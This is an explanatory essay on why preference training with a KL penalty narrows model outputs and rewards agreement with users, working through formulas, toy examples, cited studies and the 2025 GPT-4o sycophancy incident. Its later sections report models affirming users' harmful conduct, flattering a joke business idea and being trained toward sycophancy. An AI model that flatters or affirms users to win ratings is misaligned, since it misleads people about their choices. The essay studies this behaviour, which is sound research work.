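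Models show the same narrowing when asked for a random choice. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose evenly between options picked the same one in more than 94% of calls. But models differ widely. Zheng and colleagues scored randomness from 0 (always the same choice) to 1 (an even spread). On English text questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.11 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.78.

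### How a small reward gap becomes near-certainty

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, asked what a policy would look like if training solved the standard objective perfectly. In the formula for the optimal policy, the rescaling cancels out when we compare two answers:

ln(π*(A) / π*(B)) = ln(π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) + (r(A) − r(B)) / β

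The new log-odds of A over B are therefore the old log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β. Suppose A and B start out equally likely and A has a reward 0.1 higher. With β at 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues call common, the reward gap divided by β is 100. A becomes e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as likely as B.

If the two answers have the same reward, the last term is zero and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model at every β. Weakening the penalty therefore doesn't make a rare answer more likely relative to a common one with the same reward. The same holds for a less common version of the penalty that uses KL(π_ref ‖ π) instead of KL(π ‖ π_ref).

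The table applies the formula to the investor's two replies.

| Noncommittal reply's starting share | Higher-scoring reply | Its share at β = 0.2 | Its share at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Frank, by 0.4 | 12% | Almost 0 |
| 50% | Noncommittal, by 0.05 | 56% | 99.3% |
| 90% | Neither | 90% | 90% |
| 99% | Frank, by 0.4 | 93% | Almost 0 |

The policy will almost always give the noncommittal reply if that reply scores even slightly higher than the other and β, the weight on the KL penalty, is small. It will also favor the noncommittal reply if the two score the same and the reference policy already preferred it. Neither case depends on the variance of the reply's ratings. Evidence about raters is needed to settle whether they give agreeable replies a small advantage.

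In the last row, the KL penalty itself preserves an evasive habit. The frank reply scores higher but starts at a probability of 1%, and it becomes more likely than the evasive reply only when β falls below 0.4 / ln 99, or about 0.087. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in a simulation with two high-scoring answers. The formula predicted a switch at β = 0.132, and the policy's preference changed between 0.15 and 0.10.

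The table treats each kind of reply as a single answer, but each kind has thousands of wordings, and a reward model scores them differently. The total share of one kind depends on the average of exp(r/β) over its wordings, the same average that appears in the optimistic reward. Suppose every noncommittal wording scores 0.6, while half of the frank wordings score 0.2 and half score 1. Both kinds average 0.6 and start out equally likely. With β at 0.2, the trained policy would be frank 79% of the time, almost always in the higher-scoring wordings. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result, but it goes against the idea that the objective favours the kind of reply with steadier scores.

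### A guarantee that every answer survives

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) argue in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. They trained one model to write faulty reasoning steps and another to detect them. They proved that, with the penalty, the best policy gives every possible output some probability if the reference policy does, and concluded that the model writing faulty steps could not collapse.

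The proof is correct, since exp(r/β) is never zero, but it allows a reply to have a probability of 10⁻⁴³. If a billion people each asked the investor's question a billion times, they would almost certainly never see that reply. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs as the penalty weakens. Their guarantee rules out total collapse in the mathematical sense, but it doesn't limit how much collapse a user could notice.

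### Why training can narrow answers further

In practice, training can collapse onto one answer even when two earn the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either answer. All but one of the ordinary runs settled on a single number, usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start. Under the formula, equal rewards should preserve the starting ratio between the two answers. The collapse could be due to a very lopsided starting ratio or to the way policies learn.

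Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a feedback loop. A policy produces its common answers more often, so they receive more of the updates. For a simple policy that adjusts each answer separately and has no KL penalty, they derive

rate of change of ln(p(A) / p(B)) = p(A) × a(A) − p(B) × a(B)

Here p is an answer's current probability, and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average. Suppose a policy gives the noncommittal reply 40% of the time, the frank reply 10% and various poor replies 50%. The noncommittal and frank replies each earn a reward of 1, and the poor ones earn 0. Both good replies have an advantage of 0.5, but the update signal is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for the noncommittal reply and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for the frank one.

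If we follow the equation until the poor replies have fallen to 1%, the ratio of the noncommittal reply to the frank one grows from 4:1 to about 30:1. The frank reply drops from 10% to about 3%, even though both received the same reward.

Sinha and colleagues demonstrated the loop on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 routes and the other by 7. With ordinary training, the agent reached both early on but eventually went to the first almost every time. Vague encouragement might have a similar advantage if it can be worded in more ways than a specific warning, though nobody has counted the possible wordings of each.

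With a KL penalty, a flexible policy trained for long enough would return to the 4-to-1 ratio, because the formula for the optimum still holds. Their claim that collapse is inevitable under this objective, and that a KL penalty only opposes it, is therefore too strong for training that includes the penalty. But when β is small, the pull toward that ratio is weak, and *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) cites an analysis in which training with a KL penalty amplified the base model's imbalance among correct answers.

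### Binary rewards and limited models

Rewards are often binary, as when a program marks a solution right or wrong or a user gives a thumbs up or down. Every policy that produces only acceptable answers then gets the highest possible average reward, however varied its answers are. Dymetman (2026) proved in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that the KL penalty favours variety among these policies. As β approaches zero, the ideal policy approaches the base model with the unacceptable answers removed. If a base model is noncommittal 50% of the time, frank 30% and rude 20%, and raters reject only rudeness, this limit is 62.5% noncommittal and 37.5% frank.

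A real model may be unable to represent that ideal. Spreading probability over all acceptable answers in the right proportions is much harder than learning to repeat one of them, which only requires making each next word of that answer likely. When β is small, any gain in the share of acceptable answers outweighs staying close to the base model, so training pushes a limited model towards repeating one answer.

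Dymetman shows this with strings of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A string is acceptable if its first and last symbols match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible strings. The policy chose each symbol based only on the one before it, so it had no access to the first symbol when choosing the last. It put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222 when β was 0.2, and 97% on 000 alone when β was 0.1. The ideal policy would have given about 49% to the six acceptable strings other than 000, 111 and 222.

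The same limited policy could have stayed much closer to the ideal variety, but one such alternative that Dymetman computed wrote acceptable strings only 39% of the time. A developer who cared mostly about acceptability might therefore prefer the collapsed version. A policy that could represent the ideal also collapsed at small β when training started from the base model, so limited capacity isn't the whole explanation.

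The strings that survive don't require the policy to remember anything. By analogy, "take the step that feels right" suits an investor, a person changing jobs and a couple planning a move, whereas a useful warning has to use the facts in each message. A model that can't reliably connect its advice to those facts might collapse onto replies that fit every message. This is speculation from a toy example, and current models use details in a prompt far better than this policy could.

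### Raters' taste for familiar text

Raters may also prefer familiar wording for its own sake. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They point to psychological findings that people tend to like what they have seen before, and to judge easily read text as truer and better. They model the reward as

r(y) = true benefit of y + α × ln π_ref(y)

plus a noise term. The base model's probability π_ref(y) stands in for familiarity, because a model trained on a huge amount of text finds conventional sentences likely. The number α measures how much familiarity adds to the reward. Substituting this reward into the optimal policy gives

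π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true benefit of y / β)

An exponent above 1 makes the base model's likelier replies even more likely relative to the others. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.05, the exponent is 3, so a reply that was twice as likely as an equally good one becomes eight times as likely. Without typicality bias, it would have stayed twice as likely. When several replies are about equally good, training therefore favors the more familiar ones.

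To test for the bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of replies that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, and found that the more familiar reply tended to get a higher helpfulness rating. Their estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from GLM 4.5.

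These estimates can't be put directly into the formula because they are based on average familiarity per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole reply. For two replies of 100 tokens each, an α of 0.57 per token is equivalent to 0.0057 for the whole reply. The exponent would then be only 1.03 with β at 0.2, but 6.7 with β at 0.001. The bias may therefore have hardly any effect under weak optimization but a large effect under strong optimization.

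Matching replies on correctness also does not control for other qualities. Clear, relevant writing may be both more predictable and more helpful, so part of the measured effect may be good judgement rather than bias.

Conventional text isn't always vague, either. "Don't invest more than you can afford to lose" is as familiar as "follow your heart", and it states a definite view. But a warning that used this investor's circumstances would contain figures and details that are harder to predict than stock phrases. If its tokens were on average half as likely as those of the noncommittal reply, an α of 0.57 would lower its score relative to that reply by 0.57 × ln 2, or about 0.4. That would cancel the frank reply's advantage, assuming the invented scores are on the same scale as the fitted ones. The HelpSteer test did not separate vague replies from specific ones, so this remains a possibility.

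Much of the lost variety is still in the model. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked models for several responses with their probabilities, the creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as with a direct request. The probabilities may not be essential. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared this method with asking for a list of answers alone. On simple questions, with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o reached 92.8% coverage with the list alone and 87.2% with probabilities. A small Llama model reached 92.4% and 93.8%, respectively. An investor who asked for five opinions might therefore see a frank one that a single request would never produce.

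### Models that vary too much

Collapse is common but not universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) divides the rate at which two answers from a model match by the rate at which two people's answers match. A ratio above 1 means that the model's answers vary too little, and a ratio below 1 means too much.

The researchers tested four instruction-tuned models on three large opinion surveys. Three of the models varied too little, with median ratios from 1.61 to 2.92, while the fourth was close to the human level. On programming problems, where the researchers compared the structure of solutions, both Gemma models varied too little and both Qwen models varied too much, with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64.

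Further fine-tuning on human answers moved the models' ratios towards 1 from both above and below. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every model came within 10% of the human level on every survey. But a small amount of data could move a model further from the human level. The model that had started near that level rose to a ratio of 2.22 on one survey before it recovered.

This fine-tuning trained models to imitate human answers, not on human preferences. Skobelev and colleagues say that collecting more preference data does not remove the pressures towards collapse in preference training. But their results do show that fine-tuning does not inherently push diversity up or down. They also cite an earlier study in which RLHF made summaries less diverse but did not meaningfully change the diversity of answers to general instructions.

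Models also differ in the stage at which they lose variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared two versions of a model that went through the same three kinds of training on different data, and found that they lost diversity at different stages. The finished models used at least as many different wordings as before, but their outputs varied less in meaning.

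### Rewards that keep several answers alive

Developers can change the reward so that the best policy is a varied one. GX-Chen and colleagues propose mode anchored reward augmentation, or MARA. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the answers above it, the method picks the one that the reference policy finds most likely and calls it the anchor, z. Every answer y above the threshold then gets the reward

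r(z) + β × (ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y))

The added term exactly offsets the anchor's initial advantage, so all good answers become equally likely under the best policy. Answers below the threshold keep their ordinary rewards.

Suppose the reference policy is noncommittal 90% of the time and frank 10% of the time, β is 0.2, and both replies pass the threshold. The noncommittal reply is the anchor, so its reward stays at 0.6. The frank reply's reward becomes 0.6 + 0.2 × ln 9, or about 1.04, and each reply ends up with half the probability.

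MARA makes a rare frank reply more common than it would be under a policy that preserves the old ratio. But it ignores differences in quality above the threshold. The frank reply scores 0.4 higher, so with β at 0.05, ordinary training would make the policy frank 99.7% of the time if it reached its optimum. MARA would reduce that to 50% unless the developer raised the threshold above 0.6.

In the experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced the two about equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small chat model on real user prompts and scored its answers to creative questions with a reward model they had not used in training.

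| Training | Score from the separate reward model | Distinct kinds of answer | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO, a related method | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, reversed KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA scored best and produced the most kinds of answer, but the differences in the number of kinds are only suggestive because the standard errors are about 0.25. It did not restore the starting model's variety of meaning.

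Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by how often its outcome occurs, which they call inverse probability scaling. If seven of eight sampled replies are noncommittal and score 0.6, each gets 0.6 / (7/8), or about 0.69. The one frank reply, with a score of 1, gets 1 / (1/8), or 8. This cancels the advantage that common outcomes have. In the ideal case without a KL penalty, each outcome's probability becomes proportional to its reward, so the policy would be frank 62.5% of the time and noncommittal 37.5%.

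They tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have several valid answers, and measured the share of those answers a trained model found.

| Puzzle | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit some data | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules that fit some observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are much larger than MARA's on chat, but the tasks are easier to score. A program can check whether two causal graphs are the same and count how often each occurs. Pieces of advice are rarely identical, so someone has to decide which ones count as the same outcome. If every wording counted as different, each of the eight replies would occur once, and the scaling would change nothing. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that frequency estimates become noisy when there are many possible outcomes.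 They also warn that greater diversity can preserve poor answers if the reward doesn't penalize them enough.

### Variety across replies and commitment within one

None of these methods makes an individual reply more committed. Variety is a property of many replies, but a user who asks about the restaurant normally sees only one. If the policy is frank half the time, half the investors still receive empty encouragement. A policy could also score well on diversity by telling one investor to trust their instincts, another to follow their heart and a third to honour the friendship.

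Diversity can even make firm advice unreliable. If "put everything in" and "put nothing in" both pass the threshold, MARA gives them equal probability, so two people with the same savings and the same friend could get opposite advice. Such variation would make sense for a poem about the sea, where many answers are good, but the evidence favours some answers to the investor over others. A policy that collapsed onto a well-grounded warning would serve more people than one that gave the warning half the time.

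## Why the safe answer tends to agree with the user

Strong optimization can make a model almost always give the kind of reply with the highest average rating, even if its lead is small. Agreeable replies could therefore become dominant simply because people rate them slightly higher, regardless of how much ratings vary. A rival explanation is that training favors agreement because its ratings vary less. A user's message often reveals what the user believes, and a reply that matches this belief may be rated more consistently than one that contradicts it. Noncommittal agreement would be a form of risk aversion only if this second explanation is right.

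### Insurance and popularity

Suppose investors themselves rate the replies. Encouragement to go ahead always scores 0.8. A frank warning scores 3 with the half of investors who are grateful for it and −1 with the half who resent it, so it averages 1. Training that maximizes only the average score would favour the warning, but training that also penalizes variable scores could favour encouragement as insurance against a low rating. If only 40% of investors were grateful, the warning would average 0.6, and training would favour encouragement for its popularity, even without a penalty on variability.

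Agreeing for a higher average rating is easy to confuse with agreeing as insurance against a low one, because a hint about the rater's view changes both the average rating and the spread. Suppose raters give +1 to a reply that matches their own view and −1 to a reply that doesn't. If they are evenly split and the message contains no hint, agreement and correction both average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. If the message makes it 90% likely that the rater shares the user's view, agreement averages 0.8 and correction −0.8, but both have a standard deviation of 0.6. The hint makes both ratings more predictable by the same amount, so agreement's only advantage is its higher average. Agreement works as insurance only if ratings of corrections vary more than ratings of agreement, as they do with the grateful and resentful investors.

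| Situation | If agreement is insurance | If agreement is popular |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections score higher on average but vary more | Agreement can still grow | Agreement shrinks |
| The developer adds a penalty on variable scores | Agreement grows | No particular change |
| The rater is not the user | Agreement is no longer safe, unless raters adopt the user's view | Depends on why raters like agreement |

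A hired rater may think that restaurants are a terrible investment. The user's message reveals the user's opinion rather than the rater's, so encouragement is risky. Under the popularity explanation, hired raters would stop favouring agreement if people mainly like replies that match their own opinions, but not if they like replies that seem kind to the user. Less agreement with the user when raters are hired would therefore fit both explanations. Agreement that grows even where corrections have the higher average rating would be better evidence for insurance.

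### Workers who guess the boss's opinion

Economists have studied a similar incentive in firms. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the supervisor's own judgement determines their pay. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes the basic model:

- A boss wants to estimate a number, and nobody will ever learn its true value.
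- A worker can research the number, and more effort gives a more accurate result.
- The boss has a less accurate estimate of the same number.
- The worker can also find out something about the boss's estimate.

Since nobody learns the truth, the boss can only compare the worker's report with their own estimate and pay more when the two are close. This rewards research, because an accurate report will usually be closer to the boss's estimate than a careless one, but it also rewards finding out what the boss thinks.

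An invented example illustrates how strong this incentive can be. A worker researches a restaurant's yearly profit and estimates a loss of $15,000, with a typical error of $10,000. The boss's estimate has a typical error of $20,000. The worker hears a rumour, accurate to about $10,000, that the boss expects a profit of $15,000. The errors are independent and follow bell curves, and there is no other information.

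To estimate the true profit, the worker should weight each source by one over its variance. With profit measured in thousands of dollars, the research has a variance of 10² = 100. The rumour has a variance of 20² + 10² = 500, because it combines the boss's error with its own. The research therefore gets five-sixths of the weight, and the worker's best estimate is a loss of $10,000.

To predict the boss's estimate, however, the worker needs the opposite weights. As a guide to that estimate, the rumour is off by only 100, while the research is off by 500 because the boss may have made a different mistake. The worker therefore predicts that the boss will estimate a profit of $10,000. If pay falls with the square of the gap between the worker's report and the boss's estimate, the worker maximizes average pay by reporting a $10,000 profit while believing there will be a $10,000 loss.

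The worker in this model cares only about average pay, not risk. Prendergast likewise found that conformity causes inefficiency even when workers are risk-neutral. The model resembles the insurance explanation because the worker gains by matching a known opinion, but the gain is a higher expected reward, not a lower risk. The model therefore supports the popularity explanation at least as much as the insurance explanation.

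Prendergast also found that a firm may do better by giving up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. The closest equivalent in RLHF is to optimize weakly, with a large KL penalty β. This would help only if the reference policy already disagreed with users at times.

The post on Overcoming Bias objects that real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions known. In the model, a boss who did this would leave subordinates no reason to do research, so bosses should hide their estimates for as long as possible. The post suggests that real bosses have their own bosses, who also judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them.

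Chatbot users often state their opinions too. If the worker in the example knew the boss's estimate exactly, the worker would do best to report a profit of $15,000, whatever the research had found. The other assumptions also fit the investor's question fairly well, because a user rates the reply long before anyone knows whether the restaurant will survive. They fit worse when a rater can look up the answer, or when the rater is a stranger whose opinion doesn't appear in the message.

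### When optimization increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out exactly when RLHF makes a model agree more with false beliefs. Let A be 1 if a reply endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it, and let r be the reply's score. With a small β meaning strong optimization, as before, their theorem is

change in agreement rate = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)]

The covariance and the average E are both taken over the starting model's replies. The denominator is always positive, so agreement rises exactly when the covariance is positive, which happens when exp(r/β) is higher on average for agreeing replies than for corrections.

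The ideal policy multiplies the old probability of each reply by w = exp(r/β) and divides by the average of w. The new agreement rate is therefore E[A × w] / E[w]. Subtracting the old rate, E[A], leaves (E[A × w] − E[A] × E[w]) / E[w], and the numerator is the covariance of A and w.

If every agreeing reply scores 0.5 higher than every correction, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5/β).

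| Agreement before training | After training at β = 0.5 | After training at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 98% |
| 1% | 3% | 60% |

A well-informed starting model gives limited protection against strong optimization. Shapira and colleagues write that the effect practically disappears when the starting model is confident in its own knowledge and almost never agrees with the user's error. That is roughly right at a β of 0.5, but at 0.1, where optimization is stronger, a model that agreed only 1% of the time comes to agree most of the time.

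When optimization is weak, whether agreement rises or falls depends only on whether agreeing replies have the higher average score, but when it is strong, the highest scores matter most. Shapira and colleagues show this with a case in which every agreeing reply scores 1, while corrections usually score 0 and occasionally score much higher. If one correction in ten scores 3, corrections average 0.3. For a starting model that agrees half the time, training then raises agreement to 55% at a β of 2 (weaker optimization) but lowers it to 15% at a β of 0.5 (stronger optimization). The effect reverses at a β of about 1.07.

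Strong optimization favors the corrections, even though their scores are lower on average and more variable, because a few of them score very well. This is the opposite of insurance, which accepts a lower average in return for less variation. The variation here is between different corrections rather than between ratings of the same one, but standard training penalizes neither.

For best-of-N sampling, Shapira and colleagues replace exp(r/β) with U^(N−1), where U is the share of the model's replies that score no higher than the reply in question. With 16 candidates, this weight is 0.21 for a reply at the 90th percentile and about 0.00003 for one at the median. Agreement therefore increases if it is more common among the top-scoring replies than among the rest.

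### How raters create the reward gap

Optimization can amplify a preference for agreement, but the preference has to come from the reward. To trace it back to the raters, Shapira and colleagues consider only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correction. For each pair, they calculate the log-odds ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing reply, and then average over all pairs. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, this average equals the mean score of the agreeing replies minus the mean score of the corrections.

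If 62% of raters preferred the agreeing reply in every pair, the reward gap would be about 0.5. At a β of 0.1, that could be enough to raise the model's rate of agreement from 30% to 98%.

However, winning most comparisons doesn't guarantee a higher average score. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so weak optimization would slightly reduce agreement. Agreement can also win most comparisons without scoring higher on average when raters' choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, unless their preference for agreement is large compared with the model's error.

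This preference is for agreement with the user, whichever side the user takes. Raters could favour "go ahead" when an investor is eager and "hold back" when the investor is reluctant. Balancing the training data between eager and reluctant investors would not remove the bias, because a reward model could still learn to reward agreement in both cases.

### Raters who wrote the prompt

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer agreement to a correct answer. First, raters may like a reply that seems supportive or spares the user embarrassment, even if they don't share the user's belief. In earlier research that Shapira and colleagues cite, raters tended to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Second, raters may share the user's mistake and choose the reply that agrees with their own opinion.

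If shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the replies. Shapira and colleagues call this author-coupled labelling. They conjecture, but did not test, that it produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than labelling by independent raters.

The insurance explanation predicts the same result. A message directly reveals the rater's opinion only when the rater wrote it, so agreement should be safest then. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have message authors and strangers score the same replies several times on a scale. If authors' scores for corrections were higher on average than their scores for agreeable replies but varied more widely, and a policy trained on their ratings still became more agreeable, that would be evidence for the insurance explanation.

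### Reward gaps on factual questions

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions to which a user had added a wrong guess or an objection. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

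For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to be accurate and correct mistakes. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the 128 replies. The supportive replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was slightly larger when the user challenged the model's answer. It was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than 15 times as many parameters as the smallest.

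Corrections scored higher on most prompts, as they should on questions with known answers. The remaining prompts could still produce a great deal of sycophancy, though it would do little harm on some of them, such as one where the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

The different instructions may also have changed the style of the replies, for example by making supportive replies more assertive or encouraging. Shapira and colleagues did not adjust for length or strength of sentiment, and they acknowledge that part of the measured gap may therefore reflect a preference for encouraging language rather than for agreement.

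The researchers then divided the prompts by whether agreement or correction had the higher average score, and used best-of-N sampling on replies from a separate Llama model that had not yet gone through RLHF. As the number of candidates grew, the selected replies agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement scored higher, and less often on prompts where correction did. The same Llama model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

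These results favour the popularity explanation, since the average scores predicted the direction of change in both groups of prompts without any need for risk aversion. But best-of-N sampling doesn't penalise uncertain scores, so insurance could not have affected which response was selected. The results don't show what would happen under a pessimistic rule, such as taking the lowest score from several reward models.

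Safe replies could also gain an advantage earlier, when a reward model turns comparisons into scores. When most rival replies are poor, Borda count can rank steady encouragement above a divisive warning that people value more on average. Someone who saw only the gap in the reward model's average scores could then conclude that encouragement was more popular.

### How users rate affirmation

Ratings on a scale avoid this problem because they record how much people like each reply as well as which one they prefer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often models affirm what users do, then collected such ratings in three experiments.

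For that measurement, they tested 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which appears to mean 49 percentage points. On general requests for advice, the human rate was 39% and the models averaged 48 points higher. The models therefore affirmed users in about 87% of the replies that the researchers counted, more than twice the human rate. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, the differences for individual models ranged from 38 to 55 percentage points.

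The models also affirmed 51% of posters whom users of r/AmITheAsshole had judged to be in the wrong. They affirmed harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature, in 47% of their replies to descriptions of it. On the Reddit posts, the rate ranged from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen. All of these models are at least a year old, so the rates may not describe current ones.

For the advice requests and the descriptions of harmful conduct, the researchers counted only replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected the user's action. For a typical model, this left 885 replies to the 3,027 advice requests, or 29%. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain this restriction in a preprint with the same title. Human annotators could reliably tell explicit endorsement from explicit rejection, but not implicit endorsement from neutrality. Noncommittal agreement is mostly implicit endorsement or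 neutrality, which were excluded, so the 87% figure describes open affirmation.

In two of the three experiments, participants imagined being the person in a written conflict and read a reply that called them either right or wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. In all three, participants rated the affirming replies higher for quality on a seven-point scale.

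| Experiment | Participants | Rater | Rating advantage of affirming replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written conflict, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | Imagined being the user | 0.64 |
| Written conflict, with the reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | Imagined being the user | 0.90 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | Was the user | 0.46 |

This is the most direct evidence for popularity, because people rated affirming responses higher on average. The advantage is modest compared with how much raters differ. The confidence interval for the live chats, 0.27 to 0.66, implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points within each group. If the ratings are normally distributed, a random affirming chat would get a higher rating than a random critical one only about 59% of the time. But a 59% win rate corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.36, which at a β of 0.1 would raise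 agreement from 50% to about 97%.

The advantage was no larger when the rater was the real user. That seems to count against the author-coupling conjecture, but the live chats differed from the written conflicts in length and subject. Participants who read the written conflicts were also asked to see them from the user's side, which independent raters may not do.

The critical replies may also have been harsher than good advice would be. In the live chats, the researchers instructed the critical version of GPT-4o to treat the user's conduct as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Users may have disliked the condemnation rather than the correction. A reply that took the user's concerns seriously and still disagreed might have scored better.

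In the written conflicts, a favourable verdict significantly raised the quality ratings, while a warm, informal style had no significant effect. If that holds more generally, a kind but critical reply would still be rated lower than one that agrees with the user.

Higher-rated advice wasn't necessarily better for the user. After the live chats, people who had talked to the affirming version were 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They were also 13% more likely to say they would use the model again for similar questions.

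These comparisons use average ratings, so they don't show whether ratings of affirming replies also varied less. People could both like agreement more on average and differ less about it. In that case, training that penalized variable scores would favour agreement on both counts, but the higher average alone would be enough for ordinary training to favour it.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which had made replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

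OpenAI published a fuller account within days. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on the thumbs up and thumbs down that ChatGPT users give to replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift.

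A made-up example shows how a new reward could have such a large effect. Suppose the main reward scores corrections 0.5 higher than agreement, while user feedback scores agreement 0.8 higher. If the main reward gets 80% of the weight, corrections lead by 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24. If each reward gets half the weight, agreement leads by 0.15. With β at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the share of agreeing replies would rise from 8% to 82%. Only the weights have changed, and the shift doesn't depend on uncertainty in any score.

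OpenAI's usual checks did not catch the problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the update because of the positive user signals. Agreement will tend to score well on a test of whether users like a model, for the same reason that it gets high ratings from them.

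This account supports the popularity explanation, though it isn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI calls its assessment early, and several changes happened at once. It also says that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases. The incident also fits the author-coupling conjecture, because people who rate ChatGPT's replies are usually rating answers to their own messages. But OpenAI did not compare their ratings with those of independent raters.

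Some of the resulting replies were openly flattering rather than cautious. Willison, in *7 posts tagged "sycophancy"*, quotes GPT-4o's reply to a user who proposed selling excrement on a stick as a joke gift. The model called the idea "genius" and said it had the potential to "explode", and the user reported that it had recommended investing $30,000. A failed business would prove this praise wrong. If the update had mainly taught the model to avoid replies with variable ratings, a vaguer compliment would have been more likely.

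An account from Microsoft also suggests that models learn to agree because agreement gets higher ratings on average. The Decoder reports that Mikhail Parakhin, a former manager there, said the company deliberately used RLHF to train sycophantic behaviour after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities. If so, the developers were responding to users' dislike of honesty rather than to uncertainty about how users would react. This is one person's recollection and includes no measurements.

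Agreement can also increase when developers train for a different quality, such as warmth. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) compares warmer models with the originals on the same questions, with and without a user's wrong answer in the prompt. Subtracting the errors a model makes without the wrong answer leaves those that the user's belief caused. An increase in these errors could come from an association between warmth and agreement, even if nobody had rated agreement more highly or penalized uncertain scores.

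### When neutral replies sound like agreement

Popularity explains open flattery better than it explains noncommittal agreement, because a vague reply never tells users that they are right. But users may still take a vague reply as agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues left neutral replies out of their rating experiments because they found that people often interpreted such replies as implicitly affirming.

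Models can also affirm users in language that sounds impartial. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* describes a user who asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. The models seldom wrote an explicit "you're right", and participants in the experiments rated affirming and critical models as equally objective.

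A neutral reply might earn some of the approval that people give to agreement without making a claim that could turn out wrong. Suppose eager and reluctant investors both rated "take the step that feels right" as highly as open agreement. Training could then favour the vague reply whenever a message left the user's opinion unclear, because open agreement would risk endorsing the wrong plan. Maximising the average score would be enough to produce this preference, even without risk aversion. If open agreement scored 1 when it matched the user's view and −1 when it didn't, and the two views were equally likely, it would average 0, below a vague reply that always scored 0.5.

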